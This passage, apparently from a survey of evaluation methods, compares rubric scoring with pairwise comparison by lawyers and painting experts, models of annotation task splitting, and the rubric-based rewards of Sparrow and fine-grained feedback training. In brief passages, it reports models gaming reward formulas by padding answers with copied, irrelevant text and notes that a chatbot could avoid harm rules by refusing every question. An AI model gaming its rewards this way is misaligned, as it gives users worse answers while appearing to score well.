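Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves, or about 416 per paper. Grading one attempt can take a human expert tens of hours.

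Some leaves check whether the code looks right, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. With one leaf of each kind, equally weighted, an attempt that gets the wrong results can still score 67%. Starace and colleagues wanted this, so that scores would rise as agents made partial progress. But partial credit can be a poor guide to success. For one OpenAI model, scores on the code leaves alone had a correlation of only 0.48 with scores on the full rubric.

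In both benchmarks, a language model applies the finished rubric, so their scores don't show how well experts would do with it.

### When minor points outweigh a fatal error

If a client asks how long she has to appeal, a rubric might give 8 points for the correct deadline and 2 points for each of six less important items, such as naming the right court.

| | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
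|---|---|---|---|
| Correct deadline | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Six lesser matters | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 10 (50%) | 12 (60%) |

Answer B scores higher, even though a client who relies on it may lose her right to appeal. To prevent this, the deadline would have to be worth more points than all the other criteria combined. Only one criterion can be worth more than half the points, so a weighted sum can't prevent this for two different fatal errors.

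Under a long rubric, an answer can usually fail an essential criterion and still score well. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which scores financial spreadsheets on up to 129 criteria, gives its largest weight, 10.36%, to the accuracy of the final calculation. A spreadsheet that fails only this criterion keeps almost 90% of the marks. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes measuring this weakness by the share of the score an answer keeps when it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. In the appeal example, that share is 60%.

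The instructions for setting weights can create the same problem. Experts writing rubrics for *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, gave +3 to a criterion "without which the response is fundamentally flawed or incomplete" and +1 to a nice-to-have detail. If the points are simply added, a response can make up for a fundamental flaw with three such details.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and having another model rescore them with a weighted sum. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. This is especially worrying when developers use such scores as training rewards.

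One fix is a gate, a rule that lets a critical failure override the total score. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) scored conversations out of 12 but classed any conversation with a critical failure as "Weak", regardless of its score. *DeliverBench* (2026) gives fatal criteria a weight of zero and checks them separately. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the score to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

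A gate applies the weakest-link rule to a few criteria, so a mistake on one of them can again carry through to the final judgment. Experts also have to agree on which errors are fatal, but *SoK*, a survey of legal grading (Nagl, 2026), reports that law examiners disagree about this.

A grader with good criteria can still miss a fatal error. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a language model graded answers to the exam for Poland's appeal chamber for public procurement disputes, with access to the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. According to Nagl, it gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nobody tested whether a gate would have caught those errors.

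### Criteria that depend on earlier answers

Some steps in a legal answer matter only if an earlier step came out a certain way. In Nagl's example, question A, worth 4 points, decides whether question B, worth 6, arises. A student who gives a well-argued "no" to A never reaches B. If the examiner scores her out of ten, she can get at most 40% for a perfectly defensible solution, but if the examiner scores her out of four, she can get 100% for much less work than her classmates did. The examiner therefore needs a rule for comparing the two paths.

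Suppose instead that her "no" was wrong. German examination law forbids the examiner from penalising the same error again in the steps that follow from it. The examiner has to judge those steps against her decision and count only new mistakes as separate errors.

A score of zero for B doesn't show which of these happened. Graders need a way to record "does not apply" separately from "no", as they do for the sub-claim about why the minister resigned.

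### How JudgmentBench assigned the work

Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks and their rubrics from BigLaw Bench, a private benchmark owned by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks cover litigation and business transactions, and one is to rewrite an indemnification clause in the client's favour. The rubrics have 2 to 26 criteria each and include deductions for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

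A legal memo has no answer key, so Yang and colleagues created differences in quality themselves, without using either scoring method to define quality. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write with "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance, and generated 50 versions for each task and level. As a check, GPT-5.4 compared the outputs. It chose the excellent output over the good one 69 times out of 100, and the good over the intermediate 67 times, so the differences were detectable but not obvious.

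Fifty-one lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience took part. Each received the tasks in random order and alternated between the two methods. For each task, they saw three outputs, one at each level. On a rubric task, the lawyer scored all three. On a comparison task, the lawyer saw the three possible pairs and picked the better output in each, with no option to call a tie.

No lawyer used both methods on the same task, so a lawyer's rubric scores couldn't influence their comparisons of the same outputs. Lawyers could skip tasks outside their field, but not a method. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, with about 17 lawyers per task for each method.

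### Two measures of success

The win rate measures individual judgments. It is the share of pairs in which the lawyer preferred the output from the higher intended level or gave it more rubric points. Equal rubric scores count as half a win, and random guessing gives a win rate of 0.5.

The rank correlation pools all the judgments on a task. For rubrics, Yang and colleagues averaged the scores at each level. For comparisons, they used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each level from how often it beat the others. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the resulting order of the three levels with the intended order, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

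| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, averaged over tasks | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Win rate | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| Tasks where excellent ranked above intermediate after pooling | 17 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The gap in rank correlation is 0.758, while the gap in win rate is only 0.127. Part of the contrast comes from ranking just three levels. With three levels and no ties, Spearman's correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two neighbouring levels in a perfect ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

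Pooling the lawyers' judgments also widens the gap. Suppose 17 lawyers independently compare the same two levels. If each has a 66.9% chance of picking the higher one, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will be right 64% of the time, so the gap grows from 13 percentage points for individual lawyers to 29 for the majority vote.

The rank correlation is more relevant to a benchmark that pools many judgments, while the win rate is more relevant to a firm where one lawyer checks a few drafts. A single comparison went against the intended order about a third of the time. Even so, comparisons beat guessing by 0.169, while rubrics beat it by only 0.042, so the advantage of comparisons over rubrics is substantial on both measures.

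The comparisons show little consensus between lawyers, though. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, almost exactly what we would expect if each independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557). They usually saw different versions of the outputs, which may have lowered the figure. Where more than one lawyer scored the same output by rubric, agreement was moderate, at 0.442. Lawyers almost never compared the same outputs, so we can't tell from this study which method makes them agree more.

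The time saved by comparing also depends on having only three outputs, which form three pairs. Ten outputs form 45 pairs. At the median times, comparing all of them would take 86 minutes, while scoring the ten outputs by rubric would take 47. A project would have to skip nearly half the pairs to match the rubric time.

### Why the rubrics missed the difference

Outputs from two different levels received the same points on a given criterion about three quarters of the time. Even when one output was excellent and the other intermediate, the excellent one got more points in only 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. Most criteria therefore did little to distinguish the levels. Total scores still varied widely, so the lawyers weren't just giving everything full marks.

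The lawyers' results hardly changed when Yang and colleagues removed the deductions for faults, so deductions don't explain those results. Deductions mattered much more when GPT-5.4 applied the same rubrics. It gave excellent outputs more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more from them (3.0 against 1.9), so the excellent outputs had the lower total (7.3 against 7.5).

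Perhaps the rubrics were a poor match for the qualities that varied. Legal experts had written them for BigLaw Bench, not for this experiment. If a criterion is whether a memo mentions a clause, a passing mention earns the same points as a careful analysis. The mismatch was only partial, since 67 of the 84 criteria in a sample of five rubrics corresponded to one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. Qualities such as judgment and nuance probably had few criteria. Recruiting more lawyers wouldn't fix this, because averaging more scores only gives a more precise estimate of what the rubric measures.

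Lawyers may also recognise qualities that they can't list in advance, such as persuasive force or strategic judgment. These qualities can influence a comparison, but they earn no points under a rubric that has no criterion for them. The most experienced lawyers benefited least from comparing, though we might expect them to benefit most if such qualities were the main reason for the gap. Those with at least 20 years of experience had a win rate of 0.557 with comparisons and 0.506 with rubrics, while those with four to seven years had 0.743 and 0.555.

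This is weak evidence against the tacit explanation, because the senior group had only seven lawyers and they may have valued something other than the intended levels. It fits better with the idea that choosing between two texts is easier than scoring one on its own.

### Testing the effect of length

When Yang and colleagues told Claude to write better, its outputs also got longer. The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who always picked the longer text would have had a win rate of 0.993. The lawyers clearly didn't do that, but a preference for length could still have helped them match the intended order.

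To test this, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their original pairs again. The excellent output in each pair stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent output by about as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had about 1,400. The lawyers now preferred the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

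Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, then

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the original 20.3-percentage-point advantage above chance. The remaining share is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 57%.

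For outputs of equal length, the same model implies a win rate of 57%. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of judgments.

The test makes the original result much weaker evidence that lawyers were responding to judgment or nuance. But the 66% doesn't measure bias, because a longer memo may cover more exceptions and analyse them better. The new versions may also have improved in ways other than length.

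Nagl also objects that all six qualities rose and fell together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Yang and colleagues tried outputs that could be strong on some qualities and weaker on others, but only with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Comparisons still did better, with a win rate of 0.58 against 0.45 for rubrics.

### The case for rubrics

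Comparing two drafts shows which is better but not what to fix. Rubric scores can show that the weaker draft missed a change-of-control clause, and a second lawyer can check whether it did. Nagl argues that rubrics are therefore the better default for exams, since German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. Nagl is building a rubric-based grader for German law exams and so has a stake in the argument.

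Comparisons also only show how pieces of work rank against each other. The best of three bad memos still ranks first, and a student's rank can fall because stronger students took the same exam. A rubric can set a standard that doesn't depend on who else is in the group.

There is some evidence that rubrics also help human graders agree more closely. In one German mock exam that Nagl cites, graded on an 18-point scale, the spread between graders was 5.25 points in the group without a marking scheme and 2.94 in the group with one. However, graders would also become more consistent if they shared a faulty scheme.

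By contrast, Guha (2026) introduces LegalBench2, which ranks responses by pairwise preferences, on the grounds that legal quality is a matter of degree and that experts may reasonably disagree about which response is better.

Harvey also runs its own comparison system, in which its lawyers choose the output they prefer, or state that they have no preference, and then give their reasons (de la Roche, 2025, *Introducing BigLaw Bench*). Developers can use the written reasons to see what to fix, but these are harder to add up across many judgments than answers to fixed criteria.

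Harvey provided the tasks and rubrics for JudgmentBench. Snorkel AI, which supplies expert-labelled data, recruited and paid 40 of the lawyers, while the other 11 took part through their law firms' pro bono programmes. An employee of each company co-wrote the paper. Harvey uses its comparison system to measure its product against competing models, so it has a commercial interest in how people evaluate legal AI. It isn't obvious that this interest would have favoured comparisons, since the rubrics that did badly were Harvey's own. Yang and colleagues have released the outputs, so other researchers can check the result by writing new rubrics for them.

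### When experts used both methods on the same paintings

JudgmentBench had lawyers either use a rubric to judge one output at a time, criterion by criterion, or compare two outputs and give one holistic verdict. These methods differ in two ways, so the study can't separate the effect of comparing outputs from the effect of not splitting the judgment.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, used the same criteria for ratings and comparisons. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings. They separately judged brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The same experts rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared the same paintings in pairs.

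The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. Since paintings have no word count, this supports the idea that comparing is easier for reasons unrelated to length. However, agreement between experts doesn't mean their rankings were right, and a single rating from 1 to 5 is much less detailed than a legal rubric.

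Comparing also took far more judgments than rating. The experts made 45,900 comparisons, which covered just half the possible pairs, and 3,750 ratings. Having more data per painting could explain some of the extra agreement, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgments.

The comparisons ranked the paintings but gave no meaningful scores, so Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods. They chose paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on and used them as anchors for the 1-to-5 scale, while the comparisons determined the order. Two ways of calculating the scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with these anchors and 0.282 without them.

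A legal project could do something similar by using a few outputs with rubric scores that scorers agree on as anchors. Lawyers could also compare two drafts one criterion at a time, which would preserve the reasons for each choice. Nagl notes that nobody has tested anchored comparisons with a reason for each criterion. The nearest test used GPT-5 instead of lawyers. On 205 US law exam scripts, comparing pairs with the professor's rubric was no better than scoring each script with it.

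## A model of when splitting an annotation task saves effort

The physicians took almost twice as long to rate an answer sentence by sentence as to rate it whole, so splitting can add more work than it saves. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (Gandhi and Strubell, 2026) proposes a formula for predicting when a split is worthwhile. The formula covers tasks in which annotators mark words in a text and then label or connect them, such as finding every disease in a medical note, but not judgments of whether a text is true or good.

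The model is based on the idea that an annotator who finds and describes things at the same time has more to consider than one who describes things already found. This is plausible, but the formula overstates the saving, and the timing study behind the main example measured only one of the two steps separately.

### The load formula

Gandhi and Strubell give each way of organising a task a load, which is a weighted sum over its subtasks:

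Load = Σ (w₁ × new entities + w₂ × possible outputs + w₃ × input + w₄ × categories)

- **New entities** are the people, things or concepts that the annotator has to pick out for the first time.
- **Possible outputs** are all the different ways of completing the subtask that its rules allow.
- **Input** is the amount of text the annotator has to read.
- **Categories** are the options the annotator has to hold in mind, such as a list of types or the people identified so far.

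A split is worthwhile if its total load is no higher than the whole task's. The weights differ between annotators, so the same split could help a crowdworker and slow down a language model. Gandhi and Strubell don't estimate the weights for any annotator, so the formula can't yet predict how long a task will take.

The model has a separate term for new entities because of centering theory, a linguistic account of how attention moves between the people and things in a text. Each new entity requires a shift of attention. Gandhi and Strubell also cite *Clinical text annotation* (Wei, Franklin and colleagues, 2018), which timed nine annotators and found that the number of entities in a medical text affected their speed more than the number of words.

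### Finding mentions, then linking them

Gandhi and Strubell's main example is coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. "Ana told Eva that she had won" contains three mentions (Ana, Eva and she) of two people. An annotator can mark and link the mentions in one pass, or one annotator can mark them and another can link them.

The seven words form 28 possible phrases, counting single words and runs of neighbouring words. An annotator can mark or ignore each phrase, which gives 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible outputs. Three mentions can refer to two people in three ways, so the whole task has three times as many outputs. In the linking step, the annotator takes the mentions in order and decides whether each one refers to someone new or to the same person as an earlier mention. That gives one option for Ana, two for Eva and three for "she",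 or six options in total.

| | New entities | Possible outputs | Input | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 5 | 805,306,368 | 7 | 2 |
| Step 1: find the mentions | 3 | 268,435,456 | 7 | 0 |
| Step 2: link them | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Both steps | 5 | 268,435,462 | 10 | 3 |

The split requires slightly more reading but cuts the possible outputs by two thirds. The gap grows quickly as texts get longer. Ten mentions can refer to three people in 9,330 ways, but linking them one at a time involves only 55 options in total.

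### Counting the choices in bits

Most of this saving arises because the formula multiplies the numbers of options when one person makes the choices together and adds them when the choices come in separate steps, even though the choices are the same. For a menu with ten starters and ten main courses, this gives 100 options if a diner orders both courses together and 20 if they order each separately, but ordering separately isn't five times easier.

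Counting in bits avoids this problem. A choice between n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to settle it. Marking the mentions in Ana's sentence takes 28 bits with or without the split. In the whole task, deciding who they refer to adds 1.6 bits, for a total of 29.6. In the split task, linking them one at a time adds 0, 1 and 1.6 bits, for a total of 30.6. The apparent saving becomes a loss of 1 bit because the total for the whole task is calculated as if the annotator already knew that there are two people.

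*Adapting Coreference Resolution Models through Active Learning* (Yuan, Xia and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure of this kind to choose which phrases a person should label. The measure adds a model's uncertainty about whether a phrase is a mention to its uncertainty about which entity the phrase refers to. It also accounts for ambiguity, which the load formula leaves out. If the example said that Ana told Tom that she had won, every number in the table would be the same, but most annotators would link "she" to Ana without hesitating.

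Gandhi and Strubell acknowledge that they ignore ambiguity and don't separate reasonable annotations from merely valid ones. The second omission matters a great deal here, because only 610 of the 268 million ways to mark Ana's sentence have no overlapping phrases. Some projects allow a short name inside a longer one, but no sensible annotator would consider marking all 28 phrases.

The raw counts are also so large that other kinds of effort hardly affect the result. A 200-word medical note contains 20,100 possible phrases. With four types of mention, the number of possible outputs has about 14,050 digits. Unless the weight on outputs is almost zero, a split that reduces this number will pass the test no matter how much rereading it causes.

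### What the timing studies measured

The evidence for the coreference split comes from *Annotating Mentions Alone Enables Efficient Domain Adaptation for Coreference Resolution* (Gandhi, Field and Strubell, 2022). After 45 minutes of training on the software, seven annotators with a background in language processing annotated 28 medical notes. For each note, one annotator marked only the mentions and another marked and linked them.

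| Length of note | Mentions only | Mentions and links | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 words | 186 seconds | 287 seconds | 1.54 |
| About 500 words | 409 seconds | 583 seconds | 1.42 |
| About 800 words | 650 seconds | 1,306 seconds | 2.01 |
| All notes | 476 seconds | 881 seconds | 1.85 |

A repeat with ten case notes from a child welfare agency gave a ratio of 1.95, so marking mentions was almost twice as fast as doing the full task. This doesn't show that the two-step task is faster overall, because nobody timed linking as a separate step. The split saves time only if linking takes less than the remaining 405 seconds per note.

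A second annotator also has to read the note before linking anything. The notes averaged about 575 words, which takes about 150 seconds to read at 230 words a minute. That would leave about 255 seconds for linking. A direct test should be feasible, since *Model-based annotation of coreference* (2019) describes a tool that highlights the pronouns in advance and asks crowdworkers only to link them.

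The 2022 study supports having people mark mentions and leaving the links to a model. Gandhi and colleagues took a model trained on news and conversations and trained it further on medical notes. Its F1 rose from 39.1 to 56.4 when they updated the parts that represent the text and find mentions, and reached only 56.7 when they updated the linking part as well. For the same amount of annotator time, training on mentions alone improved F1 by 7–14% over training on full annotations. Gandhi and Strubell cite later work in which large language models also linked mentions well when given the correct ones.

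Under some annotation rules, the first step depends on the second. OntoNotes, a widely used collection of news and other texts, leaves out anything that a text mentions only once. An annotator following its rules can't decide whether to mark "the mayor" without checking whether another phrase refers to the same person, which is the job of the second step. The medical notes don't have this problem because their rules include single mentions. A project using the OntoNotes rules could have the first annotator mark every mention and then delete the unlinked ones after the second step, but some of the marking would be wasted.

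### Marking a name without its boundaries

Annotation can also be split into finding a name and deciding where it begins and ends. Annotators who all notice a disease may still disagree on whether to mark "severe liver atrophy" or just "liver atrophy". In Gandhi, Bada and Strubell (2026), *Decomposing Unitization and Typing for Efficient and Consistent Span-Bound Concept Annotation*, annotators mark a position inside each name and give its type, and a model trained on as few as 100–200 example sentences sets the boundaries. The paper reports higher agreement and a better use of annotators' time on biomedical and policy texts.

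An independent study found a similar saving, but with a loss of quality. In *Is Boundary Annotation Necessary?* (Andrade, Yada and Aramaki, 2024), four annotators with medical backgrounds marked diseases and symptoms in Japanese case reports. Clicking once on each name took 26% less time on average than marking its exact boundaries. Three annotators saved 30–35% and the fourth saved nothing.

The clicks covered 77% of the names in the reference annotations, compared with 84% for exact marking. Andrade and colleagues then used one model to expand the clicks into phrases and trained a second model on those phrases. The second model's F1 was 0.35 when only exact matches counted and 0.72 when any overlap counted. Training on exact markings instead gave 0.64 and 0.79. The split is therefore better suited to identifying which diseases a report mentions than to extracting their precise wording.

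### Too many questions and too much rereading

Gandhi and Strubell also describe a split that goes too far. One annotator finds the names in a text, another sets their boundaries, and others answer a yes-or-no question for each possible type of each name. With 40 names and 10 types, that is 400 questions, while picking each name's type from a list would take 40 choices.

Splitting the task raises the formula's count of categories to hold in mind from 10 to 800, because each of the 400 questions has two possible answers. The number of possible outputs still falls, so whether splitting saves effort under the formula depends on the unknown weights. The last step is easier to judge in bits. Picking one of ten types takes 3.3 bits, or 133 bits for all 40 mentions, while answering ten yes-or-no questions per mention takes 400 bits.

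The extra questions do make a single wrong answer detectable when every mention has exactly one type, because the error leaves the mention with either no type or two. Separate questions also make sense if a mention can have several types at once.

Gandhi and Strubell didn't test the over-split task on people, and the results they cite for models are mixed. One system was better at finding names when it looked for one type at a time. But GLiNER2, a small model that processes all the labels together, was more accurate and cheaper to run than a model that checked them one by one.

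Linking can be split too far in the same way. Yuan and colleagues note that earlier projects showed annotators two mentions at a time and asked whether both referred to the same thing. Forty mentions form 780 pairs, whereas an annotator who links each mention to an earlier one makes at most 40 choices.

Splitting also adds work because annotators read the same text repeatedly. The formula counts only the mention itself, one unit of input, for each yes-or-no question about a type. But someone deciding whether "cold" is an illness or a temperature has to read at least the sentence around it, and ten people answering ten questions about it may all read the same sentence. Yuan and colleagues found, both in simulations and with human annotators, that labelling phrases from the same document was more effective than labelling phrases scattered across documents. Putting all the questions about a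 passage on one screen would avoid most of the rereading, but then each question couldn't go to a different person.

The formula can also underestimate the benefit of useful splits. For example, annotators might first decide whether a phrase is a problem or a treatment, then choose from a shorter list. This may well be easier than choosing from one long list, as with the question trees in Thresh, but Gandhi and Strubell say their model doesn't capture that kind of reduction in effort.

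### Assigning subtasks under a budget

A split that increases the total work can still save money if cheaper annotators can do some of it. Gandhi and Strubell propose a procedure for assigning the subtasks. Experts annotate a sample, and every candidate, human or model, tries each subtask on it. Each subtask then goes to the cheapest candidate whose agreement with the experts meets a minimum standard.

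Suppose a project has 1,000 medical notes and these invented results from the sample:

| | Finding mentions (minimum 0.90) | Linking (minimum 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.94, $3.00 per note | 0.92, $2.50 per note |
| Crowdworker | 0.82, $1.00 per note | 0.84, $0.90 per note |
| Model | 0.70, $0.05 per note | 0.81, $0.05 per note |

The expert finds the mentions and the model links them, for a total of $3,050, compared with $5,500 if the expert did both steps. This split fits Gandhi and Strubell's advice to use the strongest annotator for finding entities, because nobody can link a mention that the first annotator missed.

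If the budget is only $2,000, no other assignment meets both standards. The next step is to consider having a stronger annotator train a cheaper one. The expert could mark 200 notes for $600, and the model, after training on those notes, could mark the other 800 for $40. With $100 for training and $50 for linking, the total is $790. When the cheaper annotator is a person, training means studying examples or instructions that the stronger one has prepared.

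The procedure chooses between such options by maximising the sum of the estimated quality scores within the budget. But it gives a trained annotator the same score as its teacher. In this example, it would give the model a score of 0.94 for finding mentions, although training on 200 notes might raise its actual score only from 0.70 to 0.85, which is below the minimum. The project should test the trained model on new notes before relying on it.

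Linking scores can be too high for a different reason. If the model scored 0.81 linking mentions that experts had marked, it will probably do worse when a weaker annotator has missed some of them. Testing it on mentions marked by whoever will do the first step would give a fairer score.

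## Rating dialogue against separate rules to train a model

Developers also use people's judgments of a model's answers to improve the model. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. They then have the language model write many answers and use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to write the kind the reward model scores highly.

Most projects ask people which of two whole answers is better, so the reward model learns an overall preference. Two projects from 2022 and 2023 split that judgment into parts, one by rule and the other by type of error.

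### Sparrow's 23 rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered questions and could quote evidence from a Google search. They wanted it to be helpful, correct and harmless, and divided these aims into 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice." They based most of the rules about harm on published research on harmful language, and the rules about helpfulness on faults in an earlier version of the chatbot. Each rule was short and made sense alone, so a rater could apply it without reading the others.

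In the main rating task, each rater saw one rule and tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. The rater then recorded whether it had, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow", with "unsure" in the middle. Glaese and colleagues dropped the unsure answers and reduced the rest to two labels. Naming one rule helped raters find violations of it. When told to look for harm in general, raters rarely tried to get financial advice, even though the list in front of them included a rule against it.

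In a separate task, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible next statements. They made this choice holistically, but they also recorded whether each statement was plausible and whether its evidence supported it.

Raters held 14,576 conversations in which they tried to make the chatbot break a rule. The published counts for the 23 rules total about 27,500 ratings, ranging from 284 for the rule on sexual aggression to 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions. The holistic task supplied about 73,000 comparisons, almost a third of them from an earlier DeepMind project.

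The rule model was a version of Chinchilla, the language model behind Sparrow. Its input was a conversation, the text of one rule and the question of whether Sparrow had followed that rule. It was trained to predict the raters' yes-or-no answers, and the probability it assigned to "yes" was the score for that rule. One model could handle all 23 rules because the rule was part of the input.

The training reward combined these scores with general preference:

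R = P + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₃) / 23 − penalties

P is the predicted preference for the reply, and rᵢ is the score for rule i. Glaese and colleagues rescaled both kinds of score to make them comparable. The penalties were for length and bad formatting. When the finished system answered a user, it wrote eight replies and chose one using a different formula, which multiplied the preference score by the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

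Both formulas are lenient compared with the weakest-link rule. Suppose a reply has a 99% chance of following each of 22 rules but a 1% chance of following the 23rd. The ordinary average of these probabilities is 0.95 and the geometric mean is 0.81. If violations were independent, the weakest-link rule would multiply the probabilities, giving 0.008. Under either of Sparrow's formulas, a reply that almost certainly breaks one rule can still win if raters would like it much more than the alternatives.

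### What the separate rules improved

When raters tried to make the final version of Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Raters also preferred its replies to those of versions given a written prompt but no further training. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a prompted version that always searched.

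Training didn't reduce violations of the five rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that they collected too little data for these rules, but the medical advice rule had 1,168 ratings, more than twice as many as the rule on threats, which is not one of the five. Their other explanations seem to fit medical advice better. Sparrow often found convincing web pages on medical topics, and many of the people who picked the best replies had never done the rule task, so they may have rewarded replies that broke a rule.

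Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules were easier to judge than a general one. Two raters independently judged each of 1,078 conversations against every rule, including the general one, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule. Because both figures come from the same conversations, this is some of the clearest evidence that splitting a judgment can raise agreement.

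Specific rules also seemed to help the reward model. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, the rule model would rank them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier that judged only whether a conversation was safe. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. However, the rule model produced its answer as text, while the classifier used a newly added output layer, which may explain part of the gap.

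### Marking errors inside an answer

Sparrow received one reward at the end of each reply, so the reward didn't show which sentence was at fault. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had annotators mark the faulty words. The answers came from T5-large, a small model that answered questions using Wikipedia passages. Annotators looked for three kinds of error:

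- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
- facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support
- information missing from the answer as a whole.

Annotators didn't check the facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant. This saved work but made one label depend on the other, so an irrelevant sentence with no factual error marked could still be false. Wu and colleagues therefore left sentences marked only as irrelevant out of the training data for the factual reward model.

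Two annotators rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed on whether a clause was irrelevant 83% of the time, whether a sentence had a factual error 92% of the time, and whether an answer was complete 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each error type and applied it at the level where annotators had agreed. Each clause received +1 or −1 for relevance, each sentence received +1 or −1 for accuracy, and the whole answer received one score for completeness. The rewards were weighted 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

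In the paper's example, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence of the answer wrongly says that it takes longer, and the second correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets a reward of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the second gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which indicates to the model which sentence to change. A holistic reward would be a single number for both sentences.

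As Wu and colleagues say, marking errors cost no more per question than collecting preferences. Both took about six minutes and cost $1.65. But annotators in the preference task read four answers and compared all six pairs, while those in the error task studied only one answer, so marking errors took about four times as long per answer.

Annotators then compared the two trained models on 200 new questions. The model trained on error types made fewer errors of fact and relevance than the one trained on preferences. Its answer was more complete on 19.5% of questions and less complete on 9.5%. Annotators preferred its answer overall on 30.5% of questions and the other model's on 24.5%. That is about 61 questions against 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

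The completeness model picked the better answer in 70.9% of test pairs and the holistic preference model in 57.2%, little better than chance. But software had built the completeness pairs from the annotators' corrected answers, so the answers in those pairs may have been easier to tell apart.

In a second experiment, on toxic language, Wu and colleagues separated the effect of splitting from the effect of better labels. They used the same automatic toxicity scorer for both methods, and either scored the finished text once or measured the change after each sentence. Average toxicity on their main measure was 0.130 with one reward and 0.081 with a reward per sentence. Feedback on where the toxicity occurred therefore seems to help even when the scorer is the same.

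### When one reward lowers another

Rules can interact during training even if annotators judge each one correctly. Wu and colleagues changed only the weight on relevance and kept the other two weights fixed, with these results according to the reward models:

| Weight on relevance | Clauses without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score | Length compared with the middle setting |
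|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 24% shorter |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | – |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 11% longer |

The reward formula explains part of this trade-off. At the middle setting, a true but irrelevant one-clause sentence gets −0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for accuracy, so adding it raises the total reward by 0.2. The increase is 0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.2, and 0.1 at a weight of 0.4. The model can easily get the accuracy reward by copying a sentence from the Wikipedia passage. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and copied large parts of the passages. When they removed only the accuracy reward, the model answered directly but invented many facts.

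No single set of weights is right for everyone. Someone who asks when France joined the American Revolution may want only a date, while a student asking the same question may also want to know about the treaty. Wu and colleagues searched for weights that let all three rewards rise during training. This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't establish what a particular reader needs.

Sparrow's rules conflicted with general preference in a similar way. Training on preference alone made raters like the replies much more but also greatly increased rule violations. Adding the rule scores and more adversarial conversations reduced the violations, and raters still preferred the replies to those of the untrained version. Too much weight on the harm rules would make the chatbot less useful, because it could avoid harm by refusing every question.

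### Models that write and apply the criteria

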